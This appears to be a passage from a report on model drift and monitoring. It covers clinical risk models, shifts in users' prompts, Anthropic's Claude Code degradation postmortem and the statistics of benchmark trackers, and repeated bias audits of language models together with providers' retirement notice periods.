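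With a fixed window, someone has to choose the length in advance. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) compared windows of 15, 30 and 45 days and found that longer ones gave steadier readings but took longer to reveal a change. Adwin's window grows while nothing changes and shrinks after an alarm. Davis and colleagues use a one-sided version that responds only to worsening calibration, and recalibrate the model on the patients left in the window. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) instead applies a CUSUM score, like the one for diesel generators, to predicted probabilities.

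Both methods detect a change that has already happened and do not estimate a crossing time. A hospital could estimate one by fitting a line to the errors in the window, but the window is short just after an alarm, so the slope is least certain then.

Davis and colleagues tested the detector on three random forests that predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on VA operations from 2013 and tracked them over nearly 1.6 million later operations, up to 2023. The detector led to two recalibrations of the mortality model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model. Four of the twelve came in 2014 and may have had little to do with ageing, since the pneumonia model already predicted about 8% too many cases when it was new. Another four came in 2020, as the pandemic began. Updating each model yearly would have meant 30 updates,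 most of them at times when the detector found no deterioration.

Recalibration stabilised the predicted risks of death and pneumonia but did not restore those two models' ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients. It also adjusted predictions for the population as a whole, which could hide problems in smaller groups. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for white patients, and the updates improved it for both groups without closing the gap.

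### Gradual decline, sudden failure and seasons

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, looked for ageing well beyond medicine. They paired four types of model with 32 datasets: 15 on flight delays, 11 on share prices, four on waiting times at hospital clinics and two on the weather. For each of the 128 pairs they ran 20,000 simulated deployments. Each one trained a model on a year of data up to a random date and tested it on data from a random number of days later. They measured

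relative error = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error just after training.

Error grew with age in 91% of the pairs, but the increases varied widely in size, so this figure does not show how many models became unusable.

Some pairs declined gradually, no faster than linearly. Others performed well for a long time and then failed abruptly. One neural network was accurate for about a year before its error rose sharply, while a linear regression trained on the same data stayed accurate. A projection from the neural network's first eleven months would have given little or no warning, as with a crack that is still incubating.

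In a third pattern, the median error stayed low while the gap between good and bad cases widened. A hospital that monitored only the median would miss this. Errors also rose and fell over the year, even for flight delays and clinic waits, where the raw data showed no obvious seasons. Someone who measured such a model from its best month to its worst would project further decline just as the model was about to improve.

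Vela and colleagues chose datasets without abrupt changes and concluded that drift in the data cannot fully explain model ageing. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the relationship between inputs and outcomes can change while a plot of the outcomes looks steady, and a model that depends heavily on that relationship will then fail sooner than one that does not. Their claim that data drift is a poor trigger for retraining is better supported, since some models still performed well on data that had clearly drifted.

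Their curves also combine thousands of models of different ages. Like a P-F interval, such a curve can help set a regular schedule, in this case for retraining, but it cannot show whether a particular model is failing early.

### Three flat years, then a drop

The VA scores more than five million patients on their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied one fixed version of the scoring formula to patients from 2016 to 2020 and treated the top tenth of scores as high risk.

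| Scores from December | Patients who had the event | High-risk patients who had the event |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% |

Any sensible projection made at the end of 2018 would have been flat. Over the next two years, the value in the last column fell by more than a fifth, and by 2020 there were about 18,000 more false positives than in 2016.

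Most of this drop comes from the lower event rate, not from worse ranking. The top tenth always contains the same share of patients, so when fewer people have the event, more of those flagged are false positives. Between 2016 and 2020 the event rate fell by 21% and the share of true positives among flagged patients fell by 22%. The AUC was stable, but the predicted probabilities no longer matched the observed rates among the patients at highest risk, who matter most for treatment decisions.

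Kolla and colleagues link the change mainly to the pandemic, but the timing does not fit well. About two-thirds of the drop appears in the scores from December 2019. The 90 days after those scores ended in March 2020, when the pandemic was only beginning to disrupt American hospitals. None of the three periods they compared isolates the change between 2018 and 2019, so its cause remains unclear.

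The pandemic did cause a step change elsewhere. Davis and colleagues describe how a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, raised 43% more alerts in the pandemic's early months, and the hospitals temporarily switched it off.

Work from 2026 also suggests that drift is slow. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, a model of heart disease risk overpredicted more over time, in line with falling rates of the disease in the UK, but the error was not large. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated five years of use and found more drift in calibration than in AUC. Weekly retraining did no better than monthly retraining, which needed a quarter of the computing.

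*Validation is not enough*, also from 2026, disputes the usual focus on changes in the patient population, because in its data declining performance was more consistently associated with hospital workflow signals than with shifts in patients' characteristics. A hospital that changes when it orders a blood test might therefore learn more by checking the model right after the change than by tracking patients' average age.

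### Late outcomes

A hospital has to wait 90 days to find out whether a 90-day prediction was right, so its latest measurement of the model's accuracy covers predictions made three months ago. A pipe inspector, by contrast, knows the pipe's thickness as soon as the gauge gives a reading.

Suppose predicted events may exceed observed events by at most 30%. The latest complete figure is 15%, for patients scored three months ago, and the excess is growing by 3 percentage points a month. At that rate, the excess will reach the limit 15 / 3 = 5 months after those patients were scored, which is two months from now. If recalibration takes two months, it should start immediately, even though the latest figure is only half the limit.

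A small hospital also has to wait for enough events to check a model. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a check requires at least 100 to 200 patients who had the event (or who did not, if those are rarer). If 1% of surgical patients die and a hospital operates on 500 a month, it takes 20 months to record 100 deaths. For a model that predicts heart disease over ten years, full outcomes arrive too late to be much use.

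Hospitals can do some checks sooner. *Validation is not enough* suggests using partial or delayed outcomes and substitute events. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a method that estimates calibration without outcomes, using summaries of new patients' data such as their average risk score. This can work when the mix of patients changes. But if a new treatment halves deaths among the same kinds of patients, the summaries stay the same and the estimate won't reflect the change.

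### Predictions that change the outcome

Acting on a correct prediction can make it look wrong. Suppose a model correctly puts 100 patients at 30% risk without treatment, and the hospital treats everyone above 25%. Treatment prevents a third of the events, so 20 occur instead of 30. The model appears to overpredict by half, which may trigger an automatic detector to recommend recalibration. The recalibrated model puts similar patients at 20%, below the treatment threshold, so the hospital stops treating them and the number of events rises back to 30.

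Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what would have happened to the treated patients without the treatment. Growing overprediction can therefore mean that the model is out of date, that treatment prompted by its scores is working, or both. Before recalibrating, a hospital needs to know which patients it treated because of their scores and roughly how well the treatment works. Withholding treatment from some high-risk patients would settle the question but would usually be unethical if the treatment is known to help.

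### US rules on drift and planned updates

The FDA regulates prediction models that count as medical devices and, as Kolla and colleagues note, has called for monitoring that tracks drift and its causes. Since the end of 2022, US law has also allowed manufacturers to get future updates cleared in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, updates within it do not need a new application. The agency finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

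A plan of this kind could cover a recalibration rule like Vanderbilt's, with the trigger, data and acceptance test fixed beforehand. That would remove the work of getting each update approved, which is one reason for leaving an ageing model alone. Kolla and colleagues want regulators to go further, with regular performance audits and standards for how much drift is acceptable.

### When users' prompts change

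A language model, which writes text in reply to a user's prompt, can also stay fixed while its use changes, though its provider may change the model too. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) tested how much changes in use matter. The study used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024, and divided its English prompts into twelve equal periods.

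Seegmiller and Preum trained three small open models on prompts and answers from the earlier periods, and a second version of each on data up to and including the test period. Both versions answered 100 new prompts from the test period, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged which answer was better. They ran similar comparisons between groups of users and between nine places, such as Tokyo and California. In these, one model had trained on data from the same group or place as the test prompts, and the other on data from a different one. In all, they trained 81 models for 192 combinations of training and test data.

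They measured the similarity of two sets of prompts on a scale from 0 to 1, on which random samples of the whole collection score 0.96. The results, averaged over the three models, were:

| Difference between training and test prompts | Similarity | Lost to the rival | Beat the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

In the abstract's phrase "large performance drops (73% average loss)", 73% is the average share of head-to-head comparisons lost, and a model can lose a comparison by a small margin. When just the time period changed, the older model lost only slightly more often than it won, though its losses tended to increase as its training data got older.

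The size of the shift does not explain the results well. Prompts differed less between user groups than between periods, yet the losses between groups were twice as high. The design may partly explain this. In the contests over time, the rival's training data also covered all the earlier periods, so the two versions had similar training data. In the contests between user groups, they had none in common. Heavy users also tended to reuse templates, so a rival trained on their prompts may have seen near-copies of the test prompts during training.

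The study's results are hard to project forward mainly because it compared the older model only with a fresher one. The older model could answer this month's prompts as well as it answered last year's and still lose more often, because the fresher model had more relevant training. To calculate a crossing time, an operator would need to set a minimum acceptable score in advance, then score the same model's answers to new prompts every month against a fixed standard.

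## A coding assistant that got worse for six weeks

Claude Code is a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic. One of Anthropic's Claude models decides what to do next, and the software around the model reads and edits the user's files and runs commands. Claude Code got worse in the spring of 2026 because Anthropic changed that software, whereas a hospital's prediction model loses accuracy because its surroundings change while its formula stays the same. In March and April, many users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and careless. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem Anthropic published that April, traced the complaints to three separate changes.

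### Three changes between March 4 and April 20

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model thinks before it acts, and at high effort it sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

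The next change, on March 26, was meant to save users money. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning, including its reasons for making edits, in the conversation. The servers also hold a temporary copy of recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper, but they discard it after a period of inactivity. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, quoted by InfoQ (2026), gave the extreme case of a user who returns after an hour to a conversation of 900,000 tokens (word fragments). Reprocessing it all would use up a significant part of the user's allowance. Anthropic therefore decided to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after an hour or more. A bug made the software keep deleting it at every later turn, so Claude continued working with less and less record of why it was doing what it was doing. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

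On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, a model that tended to be wordy. To counter this, Anthropic added length limits to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. The model had to keep text between actions within 25 words, and final answers within 100 words unless the task needed more. Together with other changes to the prompt, the limits made the model worse at coding, and Anthropic removed them on April 20.

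| Dates | Active faults |
|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Lower effort |
| March 26–April 6 | Lower effort and the caching bug |
| April 7–9 | Caching bug |
| April 10–15 | None |
| April 16–19 | Length limits |

At least one fault was active on 41 of these 47 days, or about six weeks in total.

### Why the steps looked like a slide

Each change began on a particular day but affected only some users. The lower effort affected those who kept the default, and the caching bug affected those who returned to an idle session. The bug could affect more open sessions for days after its release, as they passed an hour of inactivity. According to Anthropic, the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

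Suppose the lower effort and the caching bug each lowered average quality by 2 points. Weekly scores for Claude Code would have been normal in late February, 2 points down for most of March, and 4 points down by early April. Someone extending a line through those scores would have predicted a loss of about 6 points later in April, but Anthropic had removed both faults by April 10.

The postmortem may not cover everything that users noticed. A user named Laurenzo published an analysis of session logs that blamed a reduction in the model's thinking. VentureBeat reported that Cherny disputed the main conclusion, saying that the setting Laurenzo cited only hid the thinking from view. But Cherny also said that Opus 4.6's move to "adaptive thinking" by default had probably affected users. That move is not one of the three changes in the postmortem.

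### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but had trouble telling them apart from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems at first.

The company misjudged the lower effort rather than failing to detect its effect, because its tests had shown a small loss and it had accepted the trade-off.

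The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and everyday use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so tests that ran without a pause could not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only on the company's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

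Idle sessions are not rare among heavy users. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted 11 open on one computer and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones.

Anthropic tested the length limits for several weeks and saw no decline in the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not say how many evaluations the broader set contained, how many tasks each one had, or whether 3% means percentage points. With enough evaluations, one would show a 3% drop by chance, though the same drop in two models makes chance less likely. Removing a few lines took very little effort, so the company was right not to wait for better evidence.

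Most of the new controls apply when something changes, not on fixed dates. Anthropic plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that could make the assistant less capable will also go through a trial period and a gradual release. More employees will use exactly the same version as the public. The company is also improving its automated code reviewer. When engineers gave the reviewer all the relevant code, it found the caching bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6.

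The broader evaluations probably matter more than the trial period, because the length limits had already been through weeks of internal testing. None of these controls would catch the caching bug unless someone tests a session that sits idle for an hour.

### A similar failure in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the servers that run its models. On August 5, 2025, the system began sending 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server. On August 29, a routine change in how the servers balanced their load made this much more frequent, reaching 16% of requests in the worst hour. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. The other two bugs interfered with how the model chose each next word, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English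 answers.

Complaints then also resembled normal variation at first, and the evaluations missed the problem. Anthropic blamed this on noisy evaluations, Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules that kept engineers from reading most conversations. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve the public. Such checks can catch a fault in the servers, but the 2026 faults were in Claude Code itself, so a test that sent its questions straight to the model would have missed them.

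### What 50 tasks a day can detect

Marginlab, a company with no ties to AI developers, built a public tracker in response to the 2025 postmortem. Every day the tracker gives Claude Code 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems from the history of real software projects. It records the pass rate, which is the share of tasks whose solution passes the project's tests. According to qwesr123 in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, the tracker always uses the latest release of Claude Code and the best current model. It therefore covers changes in the surrounding software as well as in the model.

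If each task is an independent trial with probability p of success, the pass rate over n tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At a 5% significance level, the detectable change from a known baseline is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With a pass rate of 56% and 50 tasks, the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 50) = 0.138, or about 14 percentage points. The next table compares the formula with the thresholds listed in *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*.

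| Period | Tasks | Formula at 56% | Tracker's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50 | 13.8 points | 13.8 points |
| Week | 350 | 5.2 points | 4.8 points |
| Four weeks | 1,400 | 2.6 points | 2.3 points |

The tracker's weekly and monthly thresholds are slightly lower than the formula gives, so its alarms are a little more sensitive than a 5% test should be.

A fall exactly as large as the threshold has only an even chance of setting off the alarm, because random variation pushes the measured fall below the threshold half the time. To be detected four times out of five, a fall has to be about 1.4 times as large as the threshold, which is 20 points for a single day. The length limits lasted four days. If they caused a 3-point fall, the tracker would need about 1,050 runs, or three weeks, to have an even chance of detecting it, and 2,150 runs, or six weeks, to have an 80% chance.

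No such tracker could have detected the first stage of the 2025 misrouting. If 0.8% of tasks had gone to the wrong servers and all those tasks had failed, the pass rate would have dropped by less than half a point. At 50 tasks a day, a drop that small would take about two and a half years to reach the threshold.

### The four-point fall in January

In late January 2026, when Claude Code was running on Opus 4.5, the tracker flagged a fall from a baseline of 58% to 54% over 655 runs, or a little over 13 days of testing. The standard error for that many runs is 1.9 points, so a 4-point fall is 2.1 standard errors, just past the usual threshold of 1.96.

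This assumes that the baseline was exactly 58%, but the baseline is also a measurement with its own error. Several programmers objected to the assumption in a Hacker News discussion, copied on the site frontpage, and one asked why the record began on January 8, about six weeks after the model's release. If the baseline had come from another 655 runs, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of 4 points or more about one time in seven.

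Reusing tasks has the opposite effect. The tracker draws on a fixed selection and appears to repeat the same 50 tasks. A task that Claude Code always solves adds nothing to the day-to-day variation, and neither does one it never solves, so the pass rate fluctuates less than it would with new tasks every day. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this variation across 60,000 attempts. They ran each setup ten times on the same 500 tasks, according to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026). The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points, about two-thirds of the 2.2 that the formula gives for 500 new tasks at a 56% pass rate. If the same ratio holds for Marginlab's tasks, the January result looks like this:

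| Tasks | Baseline | Standard error of the difference | Size of the 4-point fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New each time | Exact | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| New each time | From 655 runs | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Reused | Exact | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Reused | From 655 runs | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The tracker's result is therefore more credible than its critics allowed, provided the baseline came from a reasonable number of runs. But with reused tasks, the result applies only to those 50 tasks. Claude Code attempted each one about 13 times, and the whole 4-point fall could come from two tasks that it went from always solving to never solving. A small edit to the system prompt could cause that without making much difference to anyone's work.

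Conditions on a given day can also affect all 50 tasks at once, and none of these standard errors account for that. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the setup of the test machines can shift coding scores by several points. A co-author of the original SWE-bench benchmark suggested in the Hacker News discussion that overloaded servers could explain some of the movement in the scores.

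Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, replied in the discussion that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the software around the model on January 26 and removed it on January 28. This fault can't easily explain the whole drop in the pass rate, because if it affected three of the 13 days, it would have had to lower the rate by about 17 points on each of them.

### A normal reading during the decline

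On April 6, when both the lower effort and the caching bug were active, the tracker's status was "Nominal", according to StanAngeloff in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*. The caching bug probably never affected the tracker, because benchmark runs don't normally sit idle for an hour. If the tracker used the default setting, the lower effort should have affected it, and by then it had a full month of readings at medium effort. In that case, either the loss on these tasks was only a few points or the baseline was too uncertain for the loss to show.

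Broken tasks may also have hidden part of the loss. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken, often because their tests reject correct solutions or check for things the instructions never mentioned. OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark in July 2026, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported. A task that fails every day can't create a false trend, but it makes a real one look smaller. If 15 of the 50 tasks were broken in this way, a 10-point fall on the other 35 would lower the total by only 7 points. Marginlab chose its tasks by hand and may have avoided some of the broken ones.

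New models cause a further problem with the baseline. *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, by Brown, describes another log of SWE-Bench Pro results, in which the pass rate rose from about 54% with Opus 4.6 to 65% with Opus 4.7. Brown sells access to competing models, so the log should be treated with some caution. But a jump of about that size would have completely hidden the effect of the length limits, which arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7. Brown sets a new baseline from the first 14 days after each release, and those 14 days would have included all four days of the fault. Nuclear plants run a similar risk when they set a new reference value for a pump after a repair.

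### How long a slide takes to show

Suppose Claude Code really did decline gradually, by one point a week, and the tracker fitted a line to its weekly pass rates. Each weekly reading covers 350 tasks and has a standard error of 2.65 points. For k weekly readings, the standard error of the slope is

2.65 / √(k(k² − 1)/12).

| Weekly readings | Standard error of the slope, points a week | Expected slope in standard errors |
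|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.88 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 0.34 | 2.9 |

The expected slope reaches twice its standard error at the seventh reading, when the pass rate is 6 points below where it started. Even then, the measured slope has only about an even chance of reaching that threshold. After two more weeks, the chance rises to more than 80%.

Slower declines take longer to detect, but not proportionally longer. A decline of half a point a week needs about 11 readings. Running more tasks helps little, because the precision of a slope depends much more on the length of the record. Doubling the tracker to 700 tasks a week would move detection only from the seventh reading to the sixth.

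Comparing each week with a fixed baseline would catch the slide of one point a week at about the same time as the fitted line, since a week is flagged when it falls about 5 points below the baseline. The fitted line needs no separate baseline, and it also gives a very uncertain estimate of when the pass rate will cross the limit. If the pass rate has slid from 56% to 50% over seven readings and the limit is 45%, the best estimate is that 5 weeks remain. The slope plus or minus two standard errors gives a decline of zero to 2 points a week, so the crossing could come in two and a half weeks or never.

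These projections assume that the decline continues, but the faults of March and April started and ended abruptly, and the longest lasted less than five weeks. A running score like the one for diesel generators suits sudden changes better than a fitted line. AI Stupid Level, another public tracker, applies such a test to its daily results and also runs two fixed tasks every hour to detect a collapse in performance.

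### What tracking adds to complaints, and its price

Users noticed both declines before Anthropic's evaluations detected them. They found the caching bug's symptoms in long, interrupted sessions that no benchmark covered, and Anthropic said their specific, reproducible examples helped it find the causes. But users also report declines that never happened. In the January discussion on frontpage, the developer of a consumer AI product wrote that heavy users always say the model is getting worse, whatever the data show. The developer had also announced improvements several times before they went live, and users immediately wrote in to praise them.

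A fixed set of tasks doesn't have that problem. Within a day or two it can rule out a collapse, and within a week it can rule out a fall of more than about 7 points. It also shows when a large change happened, which helps engineers match the change to a release. But it is too slow to replace complaints as a way of detecting the smaller losses that seem to have caused most of the trouble in 2026. For those losses, a status of "Nominal" is weak evidence that the complaints are wrong.

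Better resolution is expensive, because detecting a change half as large takes four times as many tasks. Marginlab's developer put the cost of the 50 daily tasks at $100 to $150 at Anthropic's usage prices, or $2 to $3 each, but the tracker ran on a $200 monthly subscription, which avoided most of that cost. The SWE-bench co-author recommended running 300 tasks five to ten times a day. At the same usage prices, that would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day and detect a change of about 2 points within a day.

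Checking only whether a model has changed costs almost nothing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that requests the probabilities of a single token every hour and checks them for a shift. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, this would cost $0.14 a year per model. Over more than four months, the method detected 37 suspected changes among 189 services. However, it cannot show whether a change made the answers worse, and it would have missed all three faults of 2026 because they did not affect the interface it monitors.

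Someone who suspects a bad release could instead install the previous version and run both on the same tasks on the same day. This removes the doubt about the baseline but detects only changes in the software that users install. With reused tasks, detecting a 3-point difference four times out of five would take about 2,000 attempts with each version and cost $8,000 to $12,000 in total.

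## A bias audit repeated over thirteen months

The Claude Code trackers measure a product every day, but many buyers of AI models test once and rely on the result. New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and accepts the result as evidence for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) checked whether such a result still describes a served model a year later.

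### The same founders on three dates

Facchini gave language models a short pitch for a language-learning app, along with the founder's name and university. The model had to decide whether to invest and, if so, how much in euros. The 36 names signalled the founder's gender and one of six origins. Three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were not (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged every combination of name and university 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per model.

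The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. By the second, in September 2026, Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and Together AI, whose servers Facchini had used to reach DeepSeek's model, had withdrawn it from that service. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its 2025 name. Facchini tested it again with exactly the same prompts, along with a successor from each of the four providers and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A third round in October, five weeks later, added five pitches and brought the total to 248,400 calls.

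### A premium that kept its direction but not its size

In all 16 runs on the language-learning pitch, the models favoured founders from elite universities. Facchini claims only that the effect is large enough to track, not that it is unfair. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 gave these founders €16,950 more on average. The amounts had a standard deviation of about €36,000, so the difference was 0.47 standard deviations, the unit used in the table.

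| Provider | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 0.47 | GPT-4.1: 0.37 | GPT-4.1: 0.38 |
| OpenAI | – | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.34 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.17 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 0.42 | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 0.41 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 0.61 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1: 0.24 | V4 Pro: 0.77 | V4 Pro: 0.84 |
| Mistral | Large 2411: 0.23 | Large 2512: 0.51 | Large 2512: 0.57 |
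| Anthropic | – | Claude Fable 5.1: 0.71 | Claude Fable 5.1: 0.88 |

GPT-4.1's premium fell by about a fifth in a year, but the fall is uncertain. Each run made 5,400 calls about only 36 names, and answers about the same founder tend to be similar, so they carry less information than the same number of independent answers. A test that allows for this would have had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.18, and the actual change was 0.10. The evidence that GPT-4.1's biases shifted as a group is stronger. Facchini tracked nine of them, including a bonus for French names that fell from 0.30 to zero, and a joint test found that chance alone would produce so large a shift about 1 time in 200.

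For two of the successors, whether the gap grew or shrank depends on the measure. With DeepSeek's new model, the gap in funding rate between elite founders and others grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the amount among funded founders shrank from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who tracked only the amounts would have reported a big improvement. Mistral's premium more than doubled in standard deviations but fell in euros, from €24,084 to €19,691, because the new model's amounts were much less spread out.

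### What a projection would have given

Suppose an investment fund wanted to know when GPT-4.1's premium would shrink to 0.20, a conventional benchmark for a small effect. In September 2026 the premium was 0.17 above that level and had fallen by 0.10 in a year. At that rate, it would reach 0.20 in 1.7 years, or about 20 months. Allowing for sampling error in the measured decline, even without the stricter test, it could take anywhere from one year to nearly six. But OpenAI plans to shut the model down on January 14, 2027, four months after the second round. The October reading of 0.38 also shows no sign of a continuing decline, so the premium may have dropped in a single step at some point during the year.

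Some models' premiums changed more in five weeks than GPT-4.1's had in a year. Of the five models that kept the same names between September and October, three changed by 0.07 or less, which chance could explain. Claude's premium rose by 0.17, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by the same amount. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium had varied almost as much within a single September run, from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second, so Facchini considers the model unstable rather than changed. In Claude's October run, the first fifth of the answers took 48 minutes and the rest took 18, which suggests that something changed on Anthropic's servers partway through. With only one repeat per model, Facchini could not tell whether Claude's rise was real or noise.

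When a quantity jumps like this, it is more useful to compare the margin with the size of past jumps than to divide the margin by a rate. If the limit had been 0.80, Claude's margin in September would have been 0.09, about half the size of the jump that followed.

The direction of the bias carries over from one model to the next. Across six models and six pitches, the elite premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor can expect the next model to favour elite founders too and should look for that first, much as a refinery inspector who knows about low-silicon steel measures every piece of an old line. The auditor still has to measure the size of the premium in each new model.

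### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

An earlier dispute was also about what a test counts. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising prime numbers, and that the share of its programs that ran without any editing had fallen from 52% to 10%. Many users were already complaining that GPT-4 was getting worse, and they took the results as proof.

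Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the results showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. Every number in the original test was prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost every number composite, so both versions were mostly guessing. The programs failed because the June version wrapped its code in extra text, and nobody had checked whether the code was correct.

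In a revised paper that October, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because they drew the composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 95% of those have a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor had deliberately left out such easy cases. The March version could have scored well by spotting small factors, even if it couldn't test harder numbers. The revision supports the critics on the programs. With the extra text removed, the share that passed rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

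The model's behaviour did change, though. The June version mostly did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer to the prime-number questions shrank from 638 characters to 4. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that such a change can harm users as much as a lost capability, because software built around the old behaviour may stop working. A fixed prompt is therefore a good test for a limit such as "95% of programs must run unedited", but testers also have to try other prompts when the limit is on what a model can do.

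Nor would the two readings have supported a projection. A straight line through 84% and 51% reaches zero by about November 2023.

### Changed servers, replaced models and notice periods

Facchini distinguishes two ways an audit result can go out of date. In "version drift", the provider keeps the same model but serves it differently, for instance with new safety filters, default settings or infrastructure. Anthropic did this in July 2026, when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new filter and the same weights. In "product drift", the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

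An outsider often can't tell whether a provider has replaced a model or changed how it serves one. Facchini cannot say which of these changed GPT-4.1, and the 2025 run did not record which model the server reported using. The difference matters for planning, because providers usually publish a date when they replace a model but seldom when they change how they serve it. OpenAI's documentation says only that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output.

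Facchini also compared the notice that companies promise before retiring a generally available model with the notice they gave:

| Company | Promised notice | Notice given for the audited model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Large 2411) |
| Google | None stated | 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still available |
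| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date found (DeepSeek V3.1) |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. They were the only two companies whose promises Facchini could check against practice. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case. The promises appear in web documentation that the companies can edit at any time, and none of their standard contracts guarantees a stable model.

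### Testing again when the model changes

Facchini concludes from this that auditors should repeat an audit when the provider makes changes, rather than at fixed intervals. A retirement notice, an announced redirect or a new version label in the model's responses would each be a reason to test again. This would require providers to announce such events and state in every response which version produced it.

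This is clearly better than an annual audit for models that are replaced under the same name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that a single DeepSeek name covered ten releases in nineteen months, or about one every two months, so an annual audit would have described about one release in six.

But the rule would have missed the most worrying changes in Facchini's data. No provider announced a change to GPT-4.1 or Claude Fable 5.1, and Claude's version label was the same in both runs. Facchini found these shifts by repeating the audit on chosen dates. Until providers disclose changes to their servers, scheduled checks are still needed to catch unannounced ones.

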